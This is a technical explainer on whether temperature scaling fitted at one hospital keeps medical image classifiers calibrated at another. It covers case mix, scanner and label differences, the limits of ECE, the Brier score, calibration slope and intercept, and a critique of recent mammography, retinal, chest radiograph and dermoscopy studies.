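Two hospitals with the same prevalence can still see different kinds of patients, known as their case mix. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 80% to two groups of patients, one in which 90% have the disease and one in which 70% do. The score is correct at a source hospital with equal numbers of each. At a target hospital where only 10% of these patients belong to the first group, the true rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

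A temperature of 1.47 would lower this score to 72%, but it would also raise a score of 20% to 28%. Whether that helps depends on the patients with low scores. If the second group is harder to diagnose, the true rate at a score of 20% might be 30% in that group and 10% in the first. The overall rate at the target hospital is then 28%, and the new temperature corrects both scores. If the second group has a lower risk at every score, the rate at 20% might instead be 10% in that group and 30% in the first. The overall rate is then 12%, and raising the score from 20% to 28% moves it further from the correct value.

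Even when the temperature corrects the average, patients with true risks of 90% and 70% can both receive a predicted risk of 72%. Separating them requires information that the score doesn't contain.

Chest drains provide a real example. A drain is a tube used to treat pneumothorax, so it appears in many radiographs of patients with the condition, and a network can learn to predict pneumothorax from the drain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained classifiers on CheXpert images in which 75% of the patients with pneumothorax and 25% of the others had a drain. They tested them on images with equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. On these images, one classifier was overconfident about pneumothorax in patients with drains and underconfident in patients without. At the disease rates of this test set, its probabilities would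 need to be lowered on a ward full of patients with drains and raised in an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet.

Kina and Petersen recalibrated patients with and without a drain separately, to the same prevalence. For a DenseNet, this raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on images that broke the usual pattern, such as a pneumothorax without a drain. On images that followed the pattern, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. Both AUCs changed because separate corrections alter how patients from different groups rank against each other. A single temperature for everyone could not have changed either AUC. To use this method, the hospital must know whether each patient has a drain.

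*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024) found that performance dropped considerably on images from patients with additional diseases and on lower-quality images. According to the paper, hospitals may not routinely record either attribute, so a change in how common such images are could go unnoticed.

### Scanners, stains and the appearance of disease

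A new scanner might only stretch the logits, for example by increasing the contrast of every relevant feature. But it can also affect healthy and diseased images differently. Suppose a mammography classifier relies on calcifications, small bright specks that can indicate cancer. A scanner that produces sharper images might make normal tissue look speckled and raise the logits of healthy patients, but hardly change those of patients with cancer, because the classifier already detected specks in their images. A darker stain could have a similar effect in pathology if it darkens normal cell nuclei more than the already dark nuclei of cancer cells.

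The bell-curve model from the previous section shows what correction this would need. Let the logits have mean m₀ for healthy images and m₁ for diseased ones, with the same variance s², and let the two classes be equally common. The correct log-odds are

[(m₁ − m₀)/s²] × [z − (m₀ + m₁)/2]

With a healthy mean of −3, a diseased mean of 3 and s = 3, the correct log-odds are z/1.5, so the source hospital needs a temperature of 1.5. If the new scanner raises the healthy mean to −1 and leaves the diseased mean at 3, the correct log-odds become (z − 1)/2.25, which requires a higher temperature and a constant. An image with a logit of 1 then has a true probability of 50%, but the old temperature gives 66%, and a temperature of 2.25 without the constant gives 61%. Platt scaling could fit both the temperature and the constant. If the scanner also made one class's logits more variable than the other's,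 the correct log-odds would contain a z² term, which neither method could fit.

The same formula applies when a disease looks different at the target hospital. A hospital that sees earlier cancers may have lower logits for its diseased patients and unchanged logits for its healthy ones. Castro and colleagues conclude that correcting such a change requires strong assumptions about its form. Prior correction does not correct any of these changes, because it assumes that the images within each class have stayed the same. It failed after a change of scanner in a blood-cell study described in a later section.

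Scanner effects of this size occur in practice. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) set a breast cancer classifier's threshold so that its sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from a Hologic scanner. They then used the same threshold on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUC did not drop much, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially. On images from an IMS Giotto scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.295. Matching the distribution of scores to that of the Hologic scanner raised it to 0.651, so the scores still ranked patients well and had mainly shifted relative to the threshold.

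This result doesn't establish whether a temperature would have been enough, because the matching procedure can shift the scores as well as stretch them. The patients also differed along with the scanner, since the Hologic images came from the UK and the IMS Giotto images from Hungary. A simulation in the same paper better isolates the effect of the equipment. Sharpening the images, as a software update might, suddenly upset the balance at a site where nothing else had changed.

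The AUC can stay stable with either a new scanner or a new prevalence, so a stable AUC with poor calibration does not identify the cause. Pathology departments can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same glass slides on both machines. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools* (2026) recommends such paired comparisons where feasible, and it treats a new scanner model as a major change that requires comprehensive revalidation. Plotting the new scanner's logits against the old one's would also show which correction to use. If the points fall along a straight line through zero, a new temperature is enough, but if the line misses zero, a constant is needed as well. If the points scatter widely, the scanner has changed the ranking of the slides, which neither correction can restore.

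### What counts as a correct label

Calibration is measured by comparing predicted probabilities with labels, so its meaning depends on where the labels come from. Some labels come from biopsies, which test tissue and don't depend on how the image looks. Others come from an expert panel's visual judgement of the images, or from radiology reports. Report labels reflect a doctor's reading, which Castro and colleagues note may draw on blood tests or other information outside the image. The same patient can therefore be labelled positive at one hospital and negative at another.

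Suppose a classifier's scores match biopsy results perfectly, but the target hospital evaluates it against reports that are wrong for 10% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without. Of 100 patients with a score of 80%, 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 would have positive reports. Of 100 with a score of 20%, 26 would. The classifier would therefore look overconfident. A temperature of 1.33 would match its scores to the reports but make them less accurate as probabilities of disease.

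If the reports miss 10% of the diseased patients but never give a false alarm, the shares are 72% and 18%. Both are below the scores, so no temperature can make the scores match them. More fundamentally, the hospital has to decide what the probability should refer to before it fits anything.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) combines 15 datasets from 12 countries, and it had to convert their different annotation schemes into common categories before evaluation. Even with common categories, readers at two hospitals may disagree about which images belong in them. Castro and colleagues see no clear way to correct for differences in labelling policy by adjusting the classifier, and suggest that people may have to relabel some of the images.

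Biopsy labels also have a drawback, since doctors only order a biopsy when something looks suspicious. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) notes that two public mammography collections, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, contain pathology-confirmed cases and no normal screening exams. In the screening data that Roschewitz and colleagues used to test scanners, only about 2% of images were positive. If a temperature were fitted on such a biopsy collection and used in screening, both the prevalence and the case mix would differ, and prior correction would address only the prevalence.

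### Classifiers that barely work at the target

If a classifier has an AUC near 0.5 at the target hospital, its scores carry almost no information about who is ill. Its best prediction for every patient is then the local prevalence, say 16%. Temperature scaling cannot produce this prediction, because raising T only moves every probability towards 50%. Giving every patient 50% results in an NLL of 0.693, compared with 0.440 for giving every patient 16%.

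The fitted temperature may also be moderate and appear to work even when the logits are useless. Suppose 80% of the target's images have a logit of −2 and 20% have a logit of 2, and 16% of each group have the disease, so the logits don't help identify who has it. The best temperature is 2.31, which gives the two groups probabilities of 30% and 70%. The confidence in the predicted class is 70.4% for every image. The accuracy is also 70.4%, because most patients are healthy and most predictions are "no disease".

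The ECE on the predicted class is therefore zero, even though the classifier gives a fifth of the patients a 70% probability of a disease that only 16% of them have. The ECE on the probability of disease is 0.22. Platt scaling would set the slope to zero and use the intercept to give every patient a 16% probability. These probabilities would be calibrated but would not help a doctor decide which patients to examine first.

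## Measuring calibration at a second hospital

To find out whether a temperature fitted at another hospital still works, a hospital has to compare the classifier's probabilities with its own patients' diagnoses. Studies often summarise this comparison as the change in expected calibration error (ECE) between the two sites. But ECE can rise when calibration has not changed, and it can be low even when the probabilities are useless or are wrong for every patient.

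### Noise in small test sets

Suppose a bin holds 20 images, the classifier's confidence on them is 80%, and its true accuracy on such images is also 80%. On average 16 of the 20 predictions will be right, but chance will often make it 14 or 18, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as error. The expected gap between confidence and observed accuracy is about 7 points, even though the classifier is perfectly calibrated. With n images and a true accuracy of p, the expected gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

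| Images in the bin | Expected gap, true rate 80% | Expected gap, true rate 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

A classifier that is calibrated at both hospitals can have an ECE of 0.007 at the source, with 2,000 images per bin, and 0.07 at the target, with 20 images per bin. ECE can also rise when the test sets are the same size. If the target's patients are harder to diagnose and the classifier's confidence correctly falls from 98% to 80%, sampling noise alone raises the expected gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin of 20 images from 2.7 to 7.0 percentage points.

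Noise adds much less to the measured gap when the classifier is miscalibrated. With a confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 80% and 20 images, the expected measured gap is 10.8 points, close to the true gap of 10. A small test set therefore exaggerates the calibration error of a good temperature much more than that of a bad one.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated how large a test set has to be to detect calibration errors. With fewer than 500 images, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000. Many external test sets in medicine have far fewer than 10,000 images. Zhang and colleagues had 202 radiographs from the source and at least 1,702 from the target for each disease, so noise probably inflated their source ECE more than their target ECE.

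ECE also depends on the number of bins. If 300 images all have a true rate near 80%, noise alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.07 with 15 equally full bins and 0.04 with five. A fair comparison uses the same binning at both hospitals. If one test set is much larger, it also uses random subsets of that set, each the size of the smaller one.

Bins of equal width are also a problem because a confident classifier puts most images in the top bin and only a handful in each of the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of images gave consistently more accurate estimates. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses such bins because many chest radiograph findings are rare, so most predicted probabilities are low.

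Debiased estimators subtract the expected noise. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, simulate new outcomes around the observed rate in each bin and calculate how much this inflates the gap. Suppose 17 of 20 predictions made with 80% confidence are right, a gap of 5 points. Outcomes simulated around 85% have an average gap of 7.6 points, 2.6 more than the observed gap. Subtracting this excess from the observed gap leaves a corrected gap of 2.4 points. In their experiments on photographs, the corrected estimate was closer to the true value than the usual ECE, especially with few images or many bins. The corrected value can fall slightly below zero, as Lane notes, and a hospital should read such a result as no detectable error.

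A reliability diagram can show the range of outcomes that a calibrated classifier would produce. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, draw this range as bars from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For 20 images predicted at 80%, the bar would run from 65% to 95%.

### Probabilities that carry no information

A classifier that predicts the local prevalence for every patient has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. The table compares it with a more useful classifier at a hospital where 160 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The useful classifier gives 200 patients a 70% probability of disease, and 120 of them have it. It gives the other 800 a 10% probability, and 40 of them have it.

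| Classifier | ECE | AUC | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.440 |
| 70% or 10% | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.090 | 0.311 |

Judged by ECE alone, the classifier that ignores the image is better, but the other one has the better Brier score and NLL. In practice, too, a classifier that discriminates less well can have a lower ECE. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten, 2026) tested three retinal classifiers on a second hospital's images, and the one with the lowest AUC also had the lowest ECE.

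The Brier score catches the problem because it is the sum of two parts:

Brier = Σ w × (p − o)² + Σ w × o(1 − o)

Here p is a predicted probability, o is the share of patients with that prediction who have the disease, and w is the share of all patients who receive that prediction. The first part measures calibration. The second part is small when the classifier sorts patients into groups that are nearly all sick or nearly all healthy. For the useful classifier, the parts are 0.004 and 0.086, and for the constant one they are 0 and 0.134.

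In a two-class task, temperature scaling changes p but keeps the same patients grouped together, so it cannot change the second part of the Brier score. If the score on a given set of target images falls after scaling, calibration has improved, apart from sampling noise. This makes a before-and-after comparison at the target hospital much easier to interpret than a comparison between hospitals.

The Brier score also depends on prevalence, which can differ between hospitals. A classifier that always predicts the local prevalence π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.240 at a prevalence of 40% and 0.134 at 16%. The score is better at the lower prevalence even though the classifier is equally useless at both. A low score can therefore mean little when a disease is rare. *MIRROR* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.045 and an ECE of 0.018 for a radiology network, but always predicting the network's prevalence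 would have scored 0.047 on the Brier score.

The Brier skill score adjusts for this. It is one minus the ratio of the classifier's Brier score to π(1 − π), so it is 0.33 for the useful classifier above and zero for the constant one. The Brier score itself is not zero even when the predicted probabilities are perfect. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and predicting those exact risks gave a median Brier score of 0.166.

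### Errors that cancel within a bin

In the earlier case-mix example, patients with true risks of 90% and 70% all received a score of 80%, so the score is 10 points off for every patient at both hospitals. The ECE is nevertheless zero at the source, where the two groups are equally large, and 0.08 at the target, where most of these patients have the lower risk. This difference comes only from the mix of patients, and calibration would have appeared to improve if the classifier had moved from the target to the source instead.

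In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built artificial data with three groups whose true log-odds differed from the classifier's by −1, 0 and +1. The classifier looked almost perfectly calibrated on the overall reliability diagram. At a score of 80%, these shifts mean true rates of 60%, 80% and 92%, which average 77% if the groups are equally large.

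Errors can also cancel between different scores in the same bin. Suppose half the images in a bin have a score of 71% and a true rate of 79%, and the other half have a score of 79% and a true rate of 71%. The average score and the average true rate are both 75%, so the gap is zero. Kumar and colleagues estimated the calibration error of one recalibrated network at about 0.02 with 15 bins, and at least twice that with finer bins.

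Finer bins hold fewer images, so the calibration estimate for each bin is noisier. They also cannot separate patients who have the same score. To do that, the hospital has to measure calibration within each scanner, ward or age group, with enough images in each.

Calibration errors also matter more at some scores than at others. McKenna and Carse point out that a clinic that wants to avoid missing skin cancers will use a decision threshold below 50%, so they measured ECE separately on either side of 50%. For one network, ordinary temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.026 to 0.008 below 50% and from 0.053 to 0.014 above 50%. A temperature fitted only to images scored below 50% lowered ECE to 0.006 in that range, but only to 0.029 above it.

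### Confidence in wrong predictions

Some studies also report the average confidence of wrong predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that this average rose after temperature scaling in all four of their tests, and concluded that source calibration "does not transfer safely". But their fitted temperatures were all below one, and any temperature below one raises this average.

If class k is the predicted class, its confidence is

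p_k = 1 / Σ exp(−(z_k − z_j)/T)

where the sum runs over all classes j. The predicted class has the largest logit, so no difference z_k − z_j is negative. Lowering T below one makes every positive difference count for more, which shrinks the sum and raises p_k. The only exception is an image whose logits are all equal. The correct class appears nowhere in this argument, so confidence rises for right and wrong predictions alike. The predictions themselves stay the same, so the average over the wrong ones has to rise.

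Confidence in wrong predictions can rise even when the temperature transfers perfectly. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 80% on every image and is right 85% of the time at both hospitals. The temperature fitted at the source hospital is 0.80, and it brings the ECE to zero at both hospitals but raises confidence in the wrong predictions from 80% to 85%.

A temperature above one always lowers confidence in wrong predictions, even when the transfer fails. In the earlier example with a source-fitted temperature of 1.36, this confidence falls from 98.2% to 95% at the target, but the classifier remains overconfident by 15 points. The direction of change therefore shows only whether the temperature is above or below one. To judge the transfer, the hospital needs the NLL, the Brier score or a careful estimate of calibration error.

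Confident errors are still dangerous where confident predictions skip human review. If two-class predictions above 90% skip review, scaling with a temperature of 0.80 raises confidences between 85% and 90% above that threshold, so those images skip review too, and some of their predictions will be wrong. The hospital can keep the same images under review by raising the threshold to 94%, and it should count the errors above whatever threshold it uses.

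### Calibration intercept and slope

ECE does not show what kind of correction the scores need. For a two-class task, the calibration intercept and slope do. The hospital fits a straight line to its own labelled images:

correct log-odds = slope × (z/T) + intercept

This is Platt scaling applied to logits that the source-fitted temperature has already scaled. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain, the ideal slope is 1 and the ideal intercept is 0. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate. If the intercept is 0, a new temperature of T divided by the slope makes the whole correction. Three examples from earlier sections show the difference:

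| Change at the target | Slope | Intercept | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 1.5 times as large, same accuracy | 0.67 | 0 | Raise T from 1.36 to 2.04 |
| Prevalence falls from 40% to 16% | 1 | −1.25 | Subtract 1.25 from the log-odds |
| New scanner raises the logits of healthy patients | 0.67 | −0.44 | Change both |

Many analysts estimate the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, which checks whether the average prediction matches the prevalence. This check can suggest that the logits need an added constant when they only need a different temperature. Suppose 90% of images have a logit of −4 and 10% have a logit of 4, and the true rates are 12% and 88%. The average prediction is 11% and the prevalence is 20%, so the fitted intercept is above zero, even though a temperature of 2 corrects both predictions. The hospital should fit the slope and intercept together to decide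 whether a temperature is enough.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease, based on patient data rather than images, that researchers developed at 18 centres and tested in Innsbruck. The calibration slope was 0.63 and the intercept was −1.04, so the model's predictions were too extreme and too high. Yet the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than at the development centres (31%). Correcting only for prevalence would have raised the predicted log-odds by 0.56 and worsened the overestimation.

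A classifier can have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 and still be miscalibrated at some scores, and opposite errors in different groups can cancel out. A full calibration curve is more informative, but Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. For smaller datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept.

Estimating even these two numbers takes a fair amount of data. *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports simulations in which the 95% confidence interval for the slope of a well-calibrated model was on average 0.46 wide with about 100 diseased patients and 0.33 wide with 200. If the interval ran from 0.77 to 1.23, the correct temperature could be 30% higher than the one in use or almost 20% lower. In a screening programme where 2% of images are positive, collecting 100 positive images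 takes a sample of about 5,000.

### Several images from one patient

Analysts usually compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the test set, with replacement, and recalculating the measure. Drawing individual images treats them as independent, but two images of the same patient often resemble each other. The second image then adds less information than an image of a new patient would, so the interval comes out too narrow.

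The remedy is to resample patients instead of images, keeping all the images of each patient drawn. Poyrazer and colleagues did this for 1,744 retinal photographs of 874 patients, two per patient. The disease grades of a patient's two eyes had a correlation of 0.84, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.84 = 1.84. The photographs therefore carried about as much information as 1,744/1.84 = 948 independent ones, and intervals should be about √1.84 = 1.36 times as wide as if all the photographs were independent. The exact factor depends on the correlation of the classifier's errors between the two eyes, which may differ from that of the grades. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, resampled single images from the same collection and acknowledged that their intervals may be slightly too optimistic.

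The effect can be larger when patients contribute many records. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of blood tests, resampling by patient widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.47 to 1.68. They widened most where a few patients accounted for most of the positive records, such as for one diagnosis with 21 positive records from four people.

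Resampling by patient does not remove the upward bias in ECE, because every resample adds noise. ECE is never negative, so its bootstrap interval will practically never include zero, even for a calibrated classifier. To test for miscalibration, the analyst can instead simulate diagnoses from the predicted probabilities, preserving the correlation between a patient's images, and check whether the observed ECE is unusually high compared with the simulated values. To test whether a temperature helped, the analyst should calculate the Brier score or NLL before and after scaling on the same resampled patients, and report an interval for the difference.

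## Results when the source temperature is applied unchanged

Four studies from 2026 fitted temperatures on one collection of medical images and applied them unchanged to a collection from a different hospital. On mammograms, this lowered the ECE slightly but left it very high. On retinal photographs and chest radiographs, it hardly changed the ECE. On images of skin lesions, the ECE stayed low at the new hospital, but the study did not measure it there without temperature scaling.

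A temperature fitted at the source hospital should improve calibration at the target when the classifier is overconfident at both hospitals, and worsen it when the classifier is underconfident at the source but overconfident at the target. The mammography and retinal classifiers were overconfident at the source, while the chest radiograph and skin lesion classifiers were underconfident there.

### Overconfident classifiers

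The largest calibration errors come from mammography. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five networks to detect breast cancer on CBIS-DDSM, a collection of digitised film mammograms from the US. They trained each network three times with different random seeds and fitted the temperatures on 714 images kept out of training. One network had an AUC of only 0.703 on the US images, so they left it out of the transfer tests. They applied the other four to collections from three other countries:

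| Collection | Images | With cancer | Type of image | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM, US (source) | 714 | 40% | Digitised film | Pathology and radiologists' ratings |
| CMMD, China | 1,032 | 70% | Digital | Biopsy |
| DMID, India | 509 | 23% | Mixed digital | Radiology reports |
| MIAS, UK | 322 | 16% | Digitised film | Radiology reports |

The fitted temperatures were 1.38 for ResNet-50, 1.58 for DINOv2, 1.70 for Mammo-FM and 2.11 for Mammo-CLIP. Other researchers had pretrained the last two on mammograms. These corrections are substantial, since a temperature of 2.11 lowers a confidence of 90% to 74%. The ECE fell in all 12 combinations of network and target, but only by 0.009 to 0.049. The average fell from 0.305 to 0.282, and five of the 12 values were still above 0.30.

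Gabbualoy and colleagues interpret the ECE as the gap between the predicted probability of cancer and the observed rate. By that measure, a program that gave every mammogram a 50% probability of cancer would have an ECE of 0.20 on the Chinese images, 0.27 on the Indian ones and 0.34 on the UK ones. Six of the 12 results after scaling are worse than this program's ECE on the same images.

One reason is that the networks could barely distinguish cancers from healthy tissue at the new sites, where their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 on the US images. Temperature scaling can't make up for logits that carry so little information.

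Cancer was also more prevalent in the Chinese collection than in the US one, and less prevalent in the Indian and UK collections. If cancers and healthy breasts had looked the same in every collection, the correct log-odds of cancer would have been 1.25 higher in China than in the US, 0.80 lower in India and 1.25 lower in the UK. No single correction fitted on US images could make all three adjustments. Correcting for prevalence at each site would not have been enough either. Prevalence doesn't affect the AUC, so the differences in AUC mean that the images or their labels must also have differed.

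Every network's ability to rank patients, measured by AUC, fell least on the UK images, which are film like the source images, but average calibration was worst there. After scaling, the average ECE was 0.33 on the UK images, 0.25 on the Chinese and 0.26 on the Indian. The UK set has only 322 images, so sampling noise probably added a few hundredths to its ECE, but it can't account for most of an error this large.

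Large-scale pretraining on natural images did not protect against miscalibration. DINOv2, a foundation model pretrained on 142 million such images, had the highest ECE of the four networks on both the Indian and the UK images.

The collections differ in detectors, patients, prevalence and labels at once, and Gabbualoy and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of these differences. All four collections contain far more cancers than a screening programme would find, so the errors may differ in size in screening.

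The study recommends temperature scaling at the source as a first step, followed by recalibration with local labels. Its results support the first step for overconfident networks, since the ECE never rose. But the 12 results come from only four temperatures, and the study gives no confidence intervals for the changes in ECE.

The retinal classifiers were also overconfident at the source, but only slightly. Poyrazer and colleagues trained a small network on top of each of three frozen, pretrained image encoders to detect diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need a referral. The source was APTOS 2019, a set of 3,662 photographs from Aravind Eye Hospital in India, taken with several kinds of camera. The target was MESSIDOR-2, a French collection from Brest University Hospital, taken with a single camera model. In each round of five-fold cross-validation, the researchers fitted the temperature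 on 15% of the training images, or about 440.

The average temperatures were 1.11 for MedSigLIP, an encoder pretrained on medical images and text; 1.02 for RETFound, pretrained on retinal images; and 1.28 for EfficientNet-B0, pretrained on everyday photographs. The classifiers were already close to calibrated on the Indian images, with ECEs from 0.015 to 0.024 before scaling and from 0.014 to 0.022 after.

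On the French images, scaling changed the ECE by −0.004 for MedSigLIP (to 0.109), +0.002 for RETFound (to 0.086) and −0.014 for EfficientNet-B0 (to 0.149). All three classifiers remained overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the confidence range.

Such mild temperatures could not have changed the confidences much at any hospital. At T = 1.02, a confidence of 90% becomes 89.6%, so the RETFound result hardly tests transfer. EfficientNet-B0's temperature lowers a confidence of 90% to 85%, and it removed less than a tenth of the error in France. The temperatures were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 or 0.13 across the five rounds.

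APTOS has no patient identifiers, so photographs of the same patient may be in both the training images and the calibration split. If so, a classifier would look more accurate on the calibration split than it is on new patients, and the fitted temperature would be too low.

Part of the remaining error may come from a difference in prevalence, since 40.6% of the Indian photographs showed referable disease but only 26.2% of the French ones did. Poyrazer and colleagues weighted the two classes equally in training, so the scores probably reflect a prevalence near 50%. Correcting from 50% to 26.2% would lower the log-odds of disease by 1.04, but it isn't clear that this would have helped. When the same encoders graded the French photographs on a five-level scale, RETFound and EfficientNet-B0 tended to put diseased eyes in the healthy grade, which suggests that their probabilities of disease were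 already too low for many sick patients.

Calibration deteriorated more on that five-level task. After temperature scaling, MedSigLIP's ECE was 0.029 in India and 0.216 in France, and RETFound's was 0.039 and 0.208.

### Why the weakest retinal classifier had the lowest ECE

RETFound had the lowest ECE for referral decisions on the French images, but its AUC was only 0.697. MedSigLIP had a higher ECE and an AUC of 0.915. Poyrazer and colleagues attribute RETFound's low ECE to its many probabilities near 50%. Predictions made with 55% confidence that are right 55% of the time add nothing to the ECE, but they give the doctor almost no information.

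The large share of healthy patients may also have contributed. About 73.8% of the French photographs show no referable disease. A program that ignored the photographs and gave every patient an 82% probability of being healthy would be right about 73.8% of the time. Its ECE would be about 0.082, slightly better than RETFound's, although its AUC would be 0.5.

The Brier score separates the classifiers much better. Predicting the local prevalence of 26.2% for every French patient would score 0.193. RETFound scored 0.185 (4% better), EfficientNet-B0 0.182 (6% better) and MedSigLIP 0.127 (34% better). A hospital that chose the classifier with the lowest ECE would have got probabilities hardly more useful than the local prevalence.

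This ranking applies only to frozen encoders. Poyrazer and colleagues cite earlier work in which RETFound reached an AUC of 0.822 on the same pair of datasets after its developers trained the whole network on the Indian images. MedSigLIP also received images with four times as many pixels as the other two, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Underconfident classifiers

Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each combination of network and disease. On the Stanford images, the temperatures for pneumothorax were 0.805 for ResNet-50 and 0.820 for DenseNet-121. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, they were 0.746 and 0.764. All four are below 1, so they raise confidence, turning 80% into 84% to 87%.

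At the Boston hospital, the ECE rose in two of the four cases, from 0.022 to 0.028 for ResNet-50 on pneumothorax and from 0.100 to 0.105 for DenseNet-121 on effusion. It stayed at 0.181 for ResNet-50 on effusion and fell from 0.049 to 0.046 for DenseNet-121 on pneumothorax. The confidence intervals before and after scaling overlap heavily in every case. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four cases, as it does with any temperature below one.

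The Brier score is somewhat clearer evidence, because it changes here only if calibration does. ResNet-50's score rose from 0.049 to 0.050 on pneumothorax and from 0.182 to 0.187 on effusion. DenseNet-121's stayed at 0.057 on pneumothorax and rose from 0.159 to 0.162 on effusion. The source-fitted temperatures probably made calibration slightly worse, even for ResNet-50 on effusion, where the ECE did not change. Zhang and colleagues give no interval for the difference, so the increases may be due to chance.

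The low ECEs for pneumothorax overstate how good the probabilities were. Only 5.9% of the Boston images showed the disease, so giving every patient that probability would produce a Brier score of 0.056. DenseNet-121 ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.810, but its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.057.

The strength of this study's evidence about temperature scaling depends on how well the four temperatures were estimated. Zhang and colleagues fitted them on only 202 images. They report a pneumothorax prevalence of 3.5% in CheXpert, and at that rate about seven of the 202 images would show it.

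The curvature of the NLL gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The standard error of 1/T is about 1/√(nV), where n is the number of images and V is the average variance of an image's logits under the scaled probabilities. Suppose that all 202 images had logits of size 2.5 and that the best temperature was 0.8. The confidence would then be 95.8%, and

V = 2.5² × 0.958 × 0.042 = 0.25

The standard error of 1/T is 0.14, so the 95% interval for T is about 0.66 to 1.03. The interval would differ with real logits, but a fit on 202 images could easily give a temperature of 0.8 for a classifier that needed no correction. All four temperatures below one come from the same images, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

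Zhang and colleagues trained each network for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the version with the highest average AUC on these same 202 images. Luck probably raised that version's score somewhat. If the version looks more accurate on these images than it really is, the fitted temperature will be too low, the direction that would do harm in Boston. Choosing among ten versions by AUC probably causes only a modest bias, but it adds to the noise of a small sample.

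The other three studies seem to have reused images in the same way. Poyrazer and colleagues used the same images to decide when to stop training and to fit the temperature, and Gabbualoy and colleagues apparently used the same 714 images to choose their networks and to fit the temperature. Fitting the temperature on a separate calibration split would remove the bias from this reuse.

Label differences also complicate the comparison. Some CheXpert labels mark a finding as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues counted these as positive in training, which teaches a network to give ambiguous images a high probability of disease. They excluded uncertain images from the Boston test set, which removed 19 of 1,835 images for pneumothorax and 133 for effusion. A network trained this way may give probabilities that are consistently too high, and a temperature can't correct that. Effusion had more uncertain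 labels and larger ECEs, which would be consistent with such an effect, but the two diseases also differ in how common they are.

Zhang and colleagues also split the Boston images by whether the patient had other findings. The 149 images without any had a higher ECE in most settings than the 1,686 with at least one. They attribute this to images with a single disease being less like the training data, since most positive cases in CheXpert had several findings. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that noise inflates the ECE much more with 149 images than with 1,686.

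The chest radiograph study is good evidence that a temperature fitted on a small, reused set of images can fail to help at another hospital, but weaker evidence that a carefully fitted temperature would also fail.

### Skin lesions

The most encouraging results come from dermoscopy, in which doctors photograph skin lesions through a magnifying device. In *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to distinguish seven kinds of lesion in the 10,015 images of HAM10000. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all images of each lesion in the same part of the data. In each round, they fitted the temperature on 10% of the training portion (about 800 images), the same images they had used to decide when to stop training.

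The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.757 to 0.967. Temperatures below one mean that the networks were underconfident on the calibration split, although Pınar and colleagues describe them as overconfident before scaling. The label smoothing they used in training may have caused the underconfidence. Scaling lowered the average ECE on the held-out HAM10000 images for every network. The averages ranged from 0.041 to 0.077 before scaling and from 0.027 to 0.038 after it.

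When the networks and temperatures were applied unchanged to 15,172 images from BCN20000, a collection from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, accuracy fell from 71–77% to 52–55%. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell by an average of 25 points. But the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.029 to 0.058. For ResNet-50, it was 0.027 on HAM10000 and 0.029 on BCN20000.

A classifier can stay calibrated after such a fall in accuracy only if its confidence falls too. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE, so ResNet-50's average confidence was at least 68.2% on the HAM10000 images, where its accuracy was 70.9%, and at most 57.0% in Barcelona, where its accuracy was 54.1%. Its average confidence therefore fell by at least 11 points with the temperature unchanged. Unlike in the earlier example with logits of one size, ResNet-50's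 logits evidently shrank by about enough to match the fall in accuracy.

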